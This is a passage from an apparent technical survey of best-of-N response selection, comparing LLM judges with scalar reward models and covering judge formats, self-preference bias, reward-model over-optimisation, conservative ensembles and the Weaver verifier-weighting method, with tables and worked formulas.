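Recovery is within about six points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge. The overall correlation is always higher, and it is nearly twice the recovery for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

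### Comparing two candidates directly

A judge that gives two responses the same score may still be able to pick the better one when it compares them directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by asking GPT-5 to answer A, B or "tie". Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference favored one response, the direct comparison almost always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

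In 500 of these pairs, one response came from a model told to give confusing, low-quality answers. Judges get nearly all such pairs right, and the large differences in quality give these pairs extra weight in the recovery figure. In the main test, adding the deliberately bad response to the candidates raised recovery from 21.0% to 67.2% and the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82. These 500 pairs were the same for both formats, so they inflate the figures for both formats, though not necessarily by the same amount.

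With four candidates, the evidence is mixed. On 3,741 prompts, ranking candidates by the comparisons they won raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. Landesberg then ran all six on a smaller set, and comparing did worse than scoring:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, scoring one by one | Recovery, comparing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
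| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

### Where the reference scores came from

GPT-5's recovery of 79.8% in this 40-prompt test is hard to reconcile with its 21.0% in the main test. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 60 points.

Another explanation may be that GPT-5 itself produced the reference scores. Landesberg took them from an earlier project without saying who or what had produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of responses. In that paper, GPT-5 produced the reference scores, and the judge is GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller and cheaper model.

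If these are the same reference scores, a GPT-5 judge's agreement with them should have been much higher than 0.47, because GPT-5's scores would have been compared with its own. GPT-5.2 reached 0.87. In a separate test against GPT-5.2's scores, GPT-4.1-nano's correlation was 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, very close to the main result. The 2026 paper also gives the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, as 0. Landesberg and Narayan used that setting for GPT-4.1-nano and report that it was not available for GPT-5.

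So the scores in the main test may be GPT-4.1-nano's, though this is a guess and neither paper says so. If it is right, the jump from 21.1% to 61.2% came partly from replacing a weak judge with a strong one, which would explain why comparing did worse than scoring in the small test. Either way, the difference between overall and within-prompt agreement is real, and the other judges show it too, but the 21.1% is poor evidence about GPT-5.

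Tests with independent labels are more useful here. Landesberg found a recovery of 30% on 512 competition maths problems with known answers and 32 candidates each. In a test with four candidates per prompt, recovery was 31.8% on these maths problems and 86.7% on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2. The wrong responses in RewardBench 2 seem much easier to spot than a generator's wrong solutions to hard maths problems.

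*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports better results for prompted judges on open-ended questions. Its judges were two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they chose among 4 responses, the average grade was 7.8 points higher than for a single response, and when they chose among 40, it was 17.2 points higher. GPT-OSS-120B graded the responses, so these gains partly measure agreement between related models.

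### Scoring, pairing and knockouts

The format also determines the cost. With 16 candidates, a developer has four options:

| Format | Calls to the judge | Responses read in total | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Compare every pair | 120 | 240 | 1 |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Show the whole list | 1 | 16 | 1 |

N candidates form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of N if the judge compares every pair. A knockout needs only N − 1 comparisons, because each one eliminates a candidate. Its rounds have to run in sequence, though, so it takes longer than the same number of comparisons run in parallel. A single wrong judgment can also eliminate the best candidate, which could lose once and still come first if the judge compared every pair. With 16 candidates, the best one has to win four comparisons in a row, and if the judge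 gets each one right 80% of the time, the best candidate survives only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Comparing candidates in pairs introduces position bias, which scoring them separately avoids. A developer can cancel the bias by comparing each pair in both orders, which doubles the calls to 240 for all pairs or 30 for a knockout. Like a judge that scores candidates separately, a scalar reward model needs 16 passes for 16 candidates, but each pass through a model like Skywork's uses only 8 billion parameters and generates no text.

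The best format also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues tested 13 small models on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Qwen3-8B picked the right response 32.2% of the time when it scored candidates separately and 15.3% when it ranked the whole list. Mistral 7B did better with ranking, scoring 30.6% compared with 7.9% when it scored candidates separately. Ranking the list was the best format on average, despite severe position bias.

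Longer lists are harder for judges. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on the work of research agents, which search for evidence and write up their findings. The judges were less accurate when picking a good attempt from a group with four to seven flawed ones than when comparing it with one flawed attempt at a time. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a random pick is right half the time with two candidates and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

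Another way to save money is to use a better selector only where the cheap judge is unsure. Landesberg tried this on 500 prompts, with enough budget to get the best candidate for a quarter of them. Asking the judge for a range around each score, and spending the budget where the ranges were widest, captured 26% of the extra gain available over choosing prompts at random. Spending it where the judge's top two scores were closest captured only 5%, because those scores were nearly always equal and gave little basis for choosing between prompts.

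### Which tasks favour a dedicated model

Dedicated reward models and general judges are good at different things. As the last section reported, Skywork's V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B leads Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2 by 84.1 to 79.5 but trails it in maths by 77.6 to 89.8. JudgeBench, whose 350 difficult pairs come from existing tests, shows a similar split. Liu and colleagues give these accuracies:

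| Selector | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini (low) | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

The "low" and "high" settings control how much o3-mini reasons before it answers. More reasoning added about 20 points on reasoning questions and 17 on coding, but less than 5 on knowledge. This makes sense because reasoning can help a judge solve a puzzle or trace a program, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. Skywork's model leads on knowledge by 9 points over o3-mini and by more than 17 over the far larger DeepSeek-R1. The Skywork model's lead in maths is a single pair out of 56, which is too small to mean much.

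All of these general models are old. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) reports a more recent test, in which Skywork's 8B model again did better than a general model. It scored 87.6% on RewardBench 2 and 76.4% on JudgeBench, while a prompted Qwen3-32B scored 73.2% and 61.5%. Skywork's model is a quarter of the size, but Qwen3-32B was not among the strongest general models even in 2025.

Stronger judges can reverse this result. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 842 sets of instructions, with about seven responses to each set. All the responses to a set came from the same language model, as in the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2. Human annotators checked whether the responses obeyed most of the instructions, and scripts checked the rest. One response counts as better than another only if it obeys every instruction that the other obeys and at least one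 more.

The judges had to rank the responses. The scores below are Kendall correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Average | Single request | Longer conversation | With a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 |
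| Qwen3-32B | 0.129 | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 |
| RM-R1 32B | 0.052 | 0.114 | 0.075 | −0.032 |

Skywork's model averaged 0.133, which means it ordered roughly 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. It performed close to chance when a system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, also applied. The weaker general models did no better, and RM-R1, which writes critiques, did worse than Skywork's scalar model. So among prompted judges, only strong general models have the advantage.

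The general models had one advantage in this comparison because they compared every pair of responses, or about 21 comparisons for seven responses, while the scalar models scored each response once.

The result is reversed on RewardBench 2's instruction-following tasks, where Skywork's model scores 66.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 55.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older general model, but the tasks also differ. RewardBench 2 adds one rule that a program can check, while Wen and colleagues use five or six instructions at once, some of them about tone and social situation. They also had 15 judges choose among eight responses to each of 300 new prompts, and human annotators graded the chosen responses. The judges' rankings on IF-RewardBench predicted these grades better than their rankings on older benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

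None of these comparisons includes the strongest general models of late 2026. Skywork's model has not changed since July 2025, while general models have become much better at maths and coding, so its disadvantage on those tasks has probably grown. It is harder to guess what has happened to its lead on knowledge.

### Adapting a judge by prompt

A developer can change a prompted judge's criteria by rewriting its prompt. Wen and colleagues gave the judges a checklist of the instructions and asked whether a response obeyed each one. The average correlation rose from 0.513 to 0.572 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.129 to 0.285 for Qwen3-32B. People had corrected the checklists by hand, which a developer could do for a fixed set of rules but not for every user's prompt. Judges improve even more when given information they could not have inferred, such as the personal criteria that Ma and colleagues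 gave Gemini 3 Flash.

This flexibility also means that small choices in the prompt can change the results. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured these effects in October 2026 with ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one experiment, the judges decided whether 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard questions were correct. The researchers varied the model, the level of detail in the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which made 60 different judges.

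The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the least accurate reached 92.7%. This is weak evidence of how well they would select among responses, because every judge could see the correct answer and only had to compare the response with it. That may also be why more reasoning made no difference here, although it helped o3-mini a lot on JudgeBench. The accuracy figures are also partly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed, and decided only the other 47 items by hand.

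The kinds of error varied with the prompt much more than the accuracy did. Accepted wrong answers made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with a short prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt containing detailed instructions and examples. The change is small in absolute terms. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors on 600 items, so it would accept about 17 wrong answers with the short prompt and 11 with the long one. A similar shift would matter more on harder tasks, where judges make more errors.

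The effect of such a shift also depends on how the system uses the judge. If the system returns the candidate with the highest score, raising every score by the same amount doesn't change its choice. If the judge only accepts or rejects candidates, extra false positives lower the maximum accuracy the system can reach, as in the worked example in the background section.

In a second experiment, the judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and the researchers compared their ratings with people's. The judges' average error was 0.44 points on a seven-point scale when they used finer scales (0 to 1 or 0 to 100) and 0.55 when they used coarser ones. No model was reliably the best. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity but ninth out of ten in two others. A developer who compares judges with only one prompt may therefore pick one that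 happens to suit that prompt.

### Self-preference and changes of model

Judges may also favour their own output. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini judge programs that it had written. Even after calibration against unit tests, its scores overstated their quality by 6.5 percentage points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that Gemini 3.7 Flash was by far the most lenient judge in their study, and at least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers that it accepted. They suggest that it may have favoured answers from another Gemini model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, so the study can't separate a preference for Gemini from general leniency.

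Malik and colleagues found a similar bias in dedicated reward models, which slightly favour output from their own base model. Both biases matter mainly when the candidates come from several generators.

Changing the judge's model had the largest effect overall in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiments. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time. This is a risk for developers who use a provider's model as a judge, because the provider may withdraw or replace the model, and the replacement may be a worse judge. *OSReward* (2026) ranks 27 general models by how accurately they judge attempts at computer tasks, such as filling in a form or changing a setting. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rank above all the earlier OpenAI models, but GPT-5.2 ranks below GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

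A developer can often request a dated version of a model, as Landesberg did with GPT-5, but only while the provider offers it. The provider also decides which settings are available. GPT-5 had no temperature-0 setting, so Landesberg and Narayan's reference scores contain some randomness they could not remove.

A developer who downloads a reward model can keep the same weights indefinitely. The developer can also train it on new preference pairs or edit its hidden state, as Fein and colleagues did to reduce length bias. Open general models such as Qwen3-32B offer the same control and can also take new instructions, so a developer who wants a stable selector doesn't have to choose a dedicated reward model.

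## Conservative ensembles and the over-optimisation of a reward model

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, whether the scores come from a reward model or a prompted judge. That candidate is also the most likely to be overrated, and the problem grows with the number of candidates. In the worst case, adding candidates keeps raising the score of the chosen response while its true quality falls, which is over-optimisation. One defence is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree.

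### Why the highest score tends to be too high

A reward model's score can be treated as the true quality of a response plus a random error. A candidate can score highest because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or both, so choosing the highest score selects for error as well as quality. A large positive error also becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

If quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, half of the top candidate's lead over the average is error:

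| N | Average top score | Average true quality of that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The reward model overrates its choice by 0.73 with four candidates and by 2.29 with a thousand, but true quality still rises with each increase in the number of candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this holds whenever quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The share of the chosen candidate's lead in score that is real is then Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), regardless of the number of candidates. Error of this kind therefore makes selection less useful without making additional candidates harmful.

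Quality falls only if some errors are rare and very large. If one response in 200 is bad but has a feature that earns it the top score, a set of four candidates will include one 2% of the time. A set of 100 will include one 39% of the time, and a set of 1,000 will include one 99% of the time, so best-of-1,000 will nearly always return a bad response.

Gao and colleagues give length as an example of such a feature. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. With few candidates, the responses being scored are mostly like those in the training data, so this mistake does little harm.

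### The experiment with a "gold" reward model

Asking people to judge the chosen responses at every N would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The team used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose among N candidates, and the gold model scored its choice.

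As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell. This curve fitted the results for best-of-N:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over a single response. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation eats into the gain. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it measures how far the chosen responses are from the generator's usual output, and Gao and colleagues calculated it as

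KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with a natural logarithm. To see where this comes from, take a response that scores higher than a share u of the generator's output. Best-of-N is N × u^(N−1) times as likely to return it as a single sample would be. With four candidates, the very best response becomes four times as likely and the median response half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-N returns gives the formula.

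The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore give the formula as an upper bound, crediting later work by Beirami and colleagues. The formula is much larger than the true divergence when a generator has few possible responses. If it can write only two, each half the time, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact for long responses, which almost never repeat.

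With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| N | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is always at d = α/(2β), which here means about 148 candidates. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of N, the curve is flat around the peak. Sixteen candidates already give 90% of the maximum gain, and going from 148 to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. A developer who isn't sure where the peak is can therefore stop early, losing little of the gain and saving most of the computation.

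Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and found that β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that, more data helped, but training on the same data four times did not.

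A larger generator gained less from selection because its single responses were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller generator's. This suggests that a developer can switch to a stronger generator without having to lower N, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is also a reward model. It has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes. If the gold model and the proxies both overrate long answers, the gold score will keep rising after human readers would have noticed quality falling.

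Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let it choose among N candidates, with N up to 8,192. The peak gold score across all values of N grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, while M and √M fitted much worse. Under either of the better fits, the gain from each additional comparison shrinks quickly as M grows.

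Aouad and colleagues also derive limits on how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Their bounds imply that ten times as much data supports between three and ten times as many candidates. The theory assumes that quality follows a bell curve for each prompt, but their own gold scores didn't quite follow one.

### Three ways to combine reward models

A larger reward model over-optimises less, but it needs a larger language model to start from. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to get a similar benefit from several small ones. They trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the training data. With k members that give a response the scores R₁ to R_k, they compared three ways of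 combining the scores:

- **Mean:** (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- **Minimum:** min(R₁, …, R_k)
- **Mean with a variance penalty:** mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second and third rules are conservative, meaning that they lower a response's score when the members disagree. Three members might score two responses as follows:

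| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 4.0, 1.5, 0.8 |
| Mean | 1.90 | **2.10** |
| Minimum | **1.80** | 0.80 |
| Variance | 0.007 | 1.887 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | **1.90** | 1.16 |

The mean picks B because one member gave it a very high score. The other two rules pick A, which all three members score similarly. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.1), B still wins.

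As the section on Skywork explained, training on preference pairs leaves a reward model's offset for each prompt undetermined, so one member's scores may all be several points lower than another's. This offset can change which response a conservative rule picks. Subtracting 3 from the first member's scores for both responses changes no member's ranking, and the mean still picks B. But the scores become (−1.0, 1.9, 1.8) for A and (1.0, 1.5, 0.8) for B, and both conservative rules switch to B. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during training on the square of r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected), which keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

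### Results up to 12,500 candidates

Coste and colleagues used a generator with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. Most of their tests used reward models with 44 million parameters. They trained one set of reward models on the gold model's labels and another on the same labels with 25% reversed, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They sampled up to 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring these took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

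Without label noise, all three ensembles reached a final gold score about 30% higher than the average single reward model, and none over-optimised. With noise, the lead grew to about 75%. The mean over-optimised, but the minimum and the variance penalty (with λ = 0.5) did not.

A percentage gain in a reward score is hard to interpret, because it depends on where the scale has its zero. Coste and colleagues also report how often the gold model preferred each ensemble's choice to a single model's choice at N = 12,500, with 25% label noise:

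| Size of each reward model | Mean | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

Taking the minimum won 58.3% of the time at 44 million parameters. So most of the benefit came from using five reward models instead of one, and combining them conservatively added a little more. Only the smallest reward models gained noticeably from the penalty. Going from three reward models to four helped, but adding a fifth made little difference in most cases.

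Coste and colleagues also had trouble producing over-optimisation when they repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with single reward models. They used noisy labels because the effect was hard to see without them, even with 12,500 candidates. The effect varied even between reward models that differed only in their seeds. In one set, the model with the worst validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with better losses did, so a developer can't rely on ordinary accuracy checks to find the safer model.

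Combining five small reward models can't correct a factual error that none of them detects. When the question was which airport is closest to Seattle, all three ensembles picked a short answer naming Seattle-Tacoma, but the distance given was 17.6 miles in the mean's choice, 10.7 miles in the minimum's and 23.7 miles in the penalised mean's.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, raised the main objection to ensembles, which is that reward models trained alike tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging helps only with the errors that differ. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has variance

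σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five members with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.5 between members' errors, the figure is 60%, and with a correlation of 0.9 it is 92%. Adding members can't reduce this fraction below the correlation. Correlated errors also weaken the conservative rules, since a bad response that all the members overrate has a high minimum score and a low variance across members.

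To see how much the ensemble members had in common, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds for each of three tasks, two about summaries and one about being a helpful assistant. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but they differed much more as selectors. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for assistant replies.

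The team then had other reward models score each selector's choices. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the selector scored its choices higher than models from different runs did, and this difference persisted with larger models. So fine-tuning the same base model several times, as Coste and colleagues did, produces ensemble members that share errors inherited from pretraining.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. Both beat single reward models, but neither eliminated over-optimisation. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. After reinforcement learning against the ensembles, models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. The members had all learned from the same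 preference data, and changing the pretraining seed doesn't change which replies are preferred in that data.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found the minimum worse than the other rules, whereas Coste and colleagues found it about as good as the variance penalty. The type of labelling error may explain some of the disagreement. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the errors have no common direction and each member may fit them differently. Human annotators' mistakes are more systematic, so Coste and colleagues' set-up probably makes ensembles look better than they would with human labels. Eisenstein and colleagues, however, tested selection with at most 64 candidates, which leaves less over-optimisation to prevent.

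Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since proved both halves of this result for an idealised form of optimisation, which best-of-N closely matched in their experiments. A growing ensemble approaches the performance of the true reward if its members' errors are unbiased, but adding members does not remove a bias they all share.

Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models for a diverse ensemble. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead put three scoring heads on one language model and took the lowest of the three scores, so each response needs only one pass through the large model. In reinforcement learning, the only setting they tested, this did about as well as three separate reward models. However, those three were fine-tuned copies of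 one model and may have been a weak baseline, and Eisenstein and colleagues' findings suggest that heads on a shared model will have many errors in common. Another option is to combine existing reward models and judges from different developers, weighted by their estimated accuracy, as the system Weaver does.

### Lowering the score of unusual responses

A developer with a single reward model can also penalise unusual responses directly, if those are where the worst errors occur. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows theoretically that such errors can make best-of-N fall short of the best achievable quality. For any N, there are cases where the shortfall is at least about 0.17 × ε × √N, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the generator's responses.

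The reason is that the average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. A response that the generator writes with probability 3/N has little weight in the average, so its error can be as large as ε × √(N/3). Yet N candidates will include that response about 95% of the time. Even a reward model with a small average error can therefore fail badly at a large enough N. This is a worst case, and a real reward model's largest errors may not fall on the responses where they would do the most harm.

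The paper's remedy is a sampling rule that stops the distribution of returned responses from moving too far from the generator's own. With this rule, quality doesn't fall as N grows. But Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that it is too conservative, since it holds back good unusual responses along with bad ones, and that it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. (Block is also an author of the earlier paper.)

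Their own method, which they call caution, estimates how unusual each response is:

1. Sample ordinary responses from the generator to a set of training prompts. No labels are needed.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the hidden state at one of its layers.
3. Train a small second network to predict that hidden state from the prompt and response.
4. At inference time, subtract λ times the network's squared prediction error from the reward model's score.

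The small network predicts well only for responses like those it has seen, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a response is. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same signal for the opposite purpose, as a bonus that encourages an agent to explore.

Yu and colleagues trained the small network on responses to GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, and tested it with up to 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512, in percent:

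| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the fall in accuracy and raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues also report a gain of 15.5%, but this is the relative difference between their method's peak accuracy and the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. When both choose among 512 candidates, their method is 9.6 points more accurate.

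The last row is the most surprising because caution alone did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the two other benchmarks, even though it ignores the reward model's score and returns the most typical response. So adding the reward model's score helped little on GSM8K and made results worse on the other two. Majority voting also favours typical answers and needs no second network, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

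Some of the effect may also come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model gave nearly its highest score to a long, wrong solution that lacked the required final line with the answer. Caution moved it down to 996th out of 1,000. If the grader needs that line to find the answer, avoiding oddly formatted responses would raise accuracy even if the reasoning were no better. The reward model's 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard also suggests a format problem, because many of the questions have only a few possible answers and guessing would do better on those.

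### When over-optimisation appears in practice

The number of candidates alone doesn't predict over-optimisation. On problems with known answers, Skywork's V2 models almost always gave better results as the number of candidates rose to 32, but on one set of personalised texts, choosing from 64 gave a worse result than taking the first. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell when either of two small V2 models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, chose from a large number of candidates. Some selectors for software agents also get worse as the number of attempts grows.

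*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) explains this with a simple model in which responses are numbers and the selector picks the one closest to its target. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the generator's guesses are spread around 9. If the selector's target is 10.1, more guesses nearly always help. If its target is 12, choosing among a few guesses first moves the result from 9 towards 10, but with many guesses the result approaches 12, which is further from the right answer than the generator's average. The best number of guesses, N, is finite only when the selector's target is far enough from the right answer, and it is smaller when the target is badly wrong.

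Their tests on GSM8K show the same pattern. When a prompted Mistral-7B judged solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results were best with a limited number of candidates. With a process reward model trained for maths, the results kept improving almost steadily as the number of candidates grew.

Halder and Pehlevan also tried choosing less greedily, by returning each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(score/T). At T = 0 this is ordinary best-of-N, and at a very high T it is a random choice. With the weak judge, an intermediate T worked best. A developer who can't improve a selector can therefore rely on it less by raising T or lowering N.

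Finding the best N takes a sample of prompts from the real task with known answers, but it doesn't require a separate run for every N. Coste and colleagues use a method from the WebGPT paper, which samples one large pool of m responses per prompt and sorts them from the lowest score to the highest. The probability that the response in position i is the top scorer in a random group of N is

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N),

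with C as in the formula for Pass@K. Adding up these probabilities for the correct responses gives the expected accuracy at that N. If a pool of four is, in order of score, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, the accuracy is 25% for N = 1, 33% for N = 2, 25% for N = 3 and 0% for N = 4. Averaged over a few hundred prompts, the same calculation shows where a selector's accuracy peaks on that task.

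## Weaver: combining many different reward models and judges

Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B and compared ways of choosing one. When they averaged the scores of the top ten reward models on RewardBench, the chosen answer was right 69.1% of the time across four benchmarks, barely better than taking a single response (68.4%). The highest-ranked reward model did better alone, at 72.7%, and majority voting reached 72.2%.

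This is surprising, because reward models from different developers should share fewer errors than the near-identical ones in the last section. One reason is that an average weights every model equally, even though their accuracy varies a lot. The paper reports accuracy differences of up to 37.5 points between verifiers, its term for both reward models and judges. (Its detailed results give ranges of 27 to 32 points for the larger models and 34 to 41 for the smaller ones.) Another reason is that the scores aren't directly comparable. Some models produce scores of any size and others stay between 0 and 1, and even after rescaling, 0.8 may be high for one model and ordinary for another.

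The leaderboard was also a poor guide to which models to use. On MATH-500, the top-ranked reward model chose correctly 78.2% of the time, while the best one in the researchers' collection, which they could identify only by using the correct answers, reached 94.4%.

Weaver weights each verifier by its estimated accuracy. It estimates accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree with each other, so it needs very few labelled answers.

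### From scores to a weighted vote

Weaver combines up to 33 open models, including scalar reward models, process reward models and prompted judges:

1. Rescale each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Convert each score into a yes or no vote, using a threshold. Five to ten questions with known answers, about 1% of the benchmark, help to set the thresholds and show what share of candidates is correct.
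3. Drop verifiers that nearly always vote the same way. If between 20% and 80% of candidates are correct, a verifier stays only if it accepts between 20% and 80% of them.
4. Estimate how often each remaining verifier accepts correct candidates and rejects wrong ones.
5. Combine the votes into a probability that each candidate is correct, and return the candidate with the highest probability.

Step 4 works because accurate verifiers agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones, as long as their errors are independent. In a simple case, each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong candidates. Two verifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

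agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If e = 2a − 1 for each verifier, this becomes e₁e₂ = 2 × agreement − 1. Three verifiers give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies. Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 66% of candidates, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. Then e₁e₂ = 0.32, e₁e₃ = 0.16 and e₂e₃ = 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and a₁ is 90%. The same steps give 70% and 60% for the other two.

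The equations have a second solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 30% and 40%. Weaver must therefore assume that most verifiers are better than chance, which is one reason it drops bad ones first. The full method estimates separate rates for correct and wrong candidates, choosing those that best fit all pairs of verifiers at once.

Step 5 uses Bayes' rule:

P(correct | votes) = πC / (πC + (1 − π)W)

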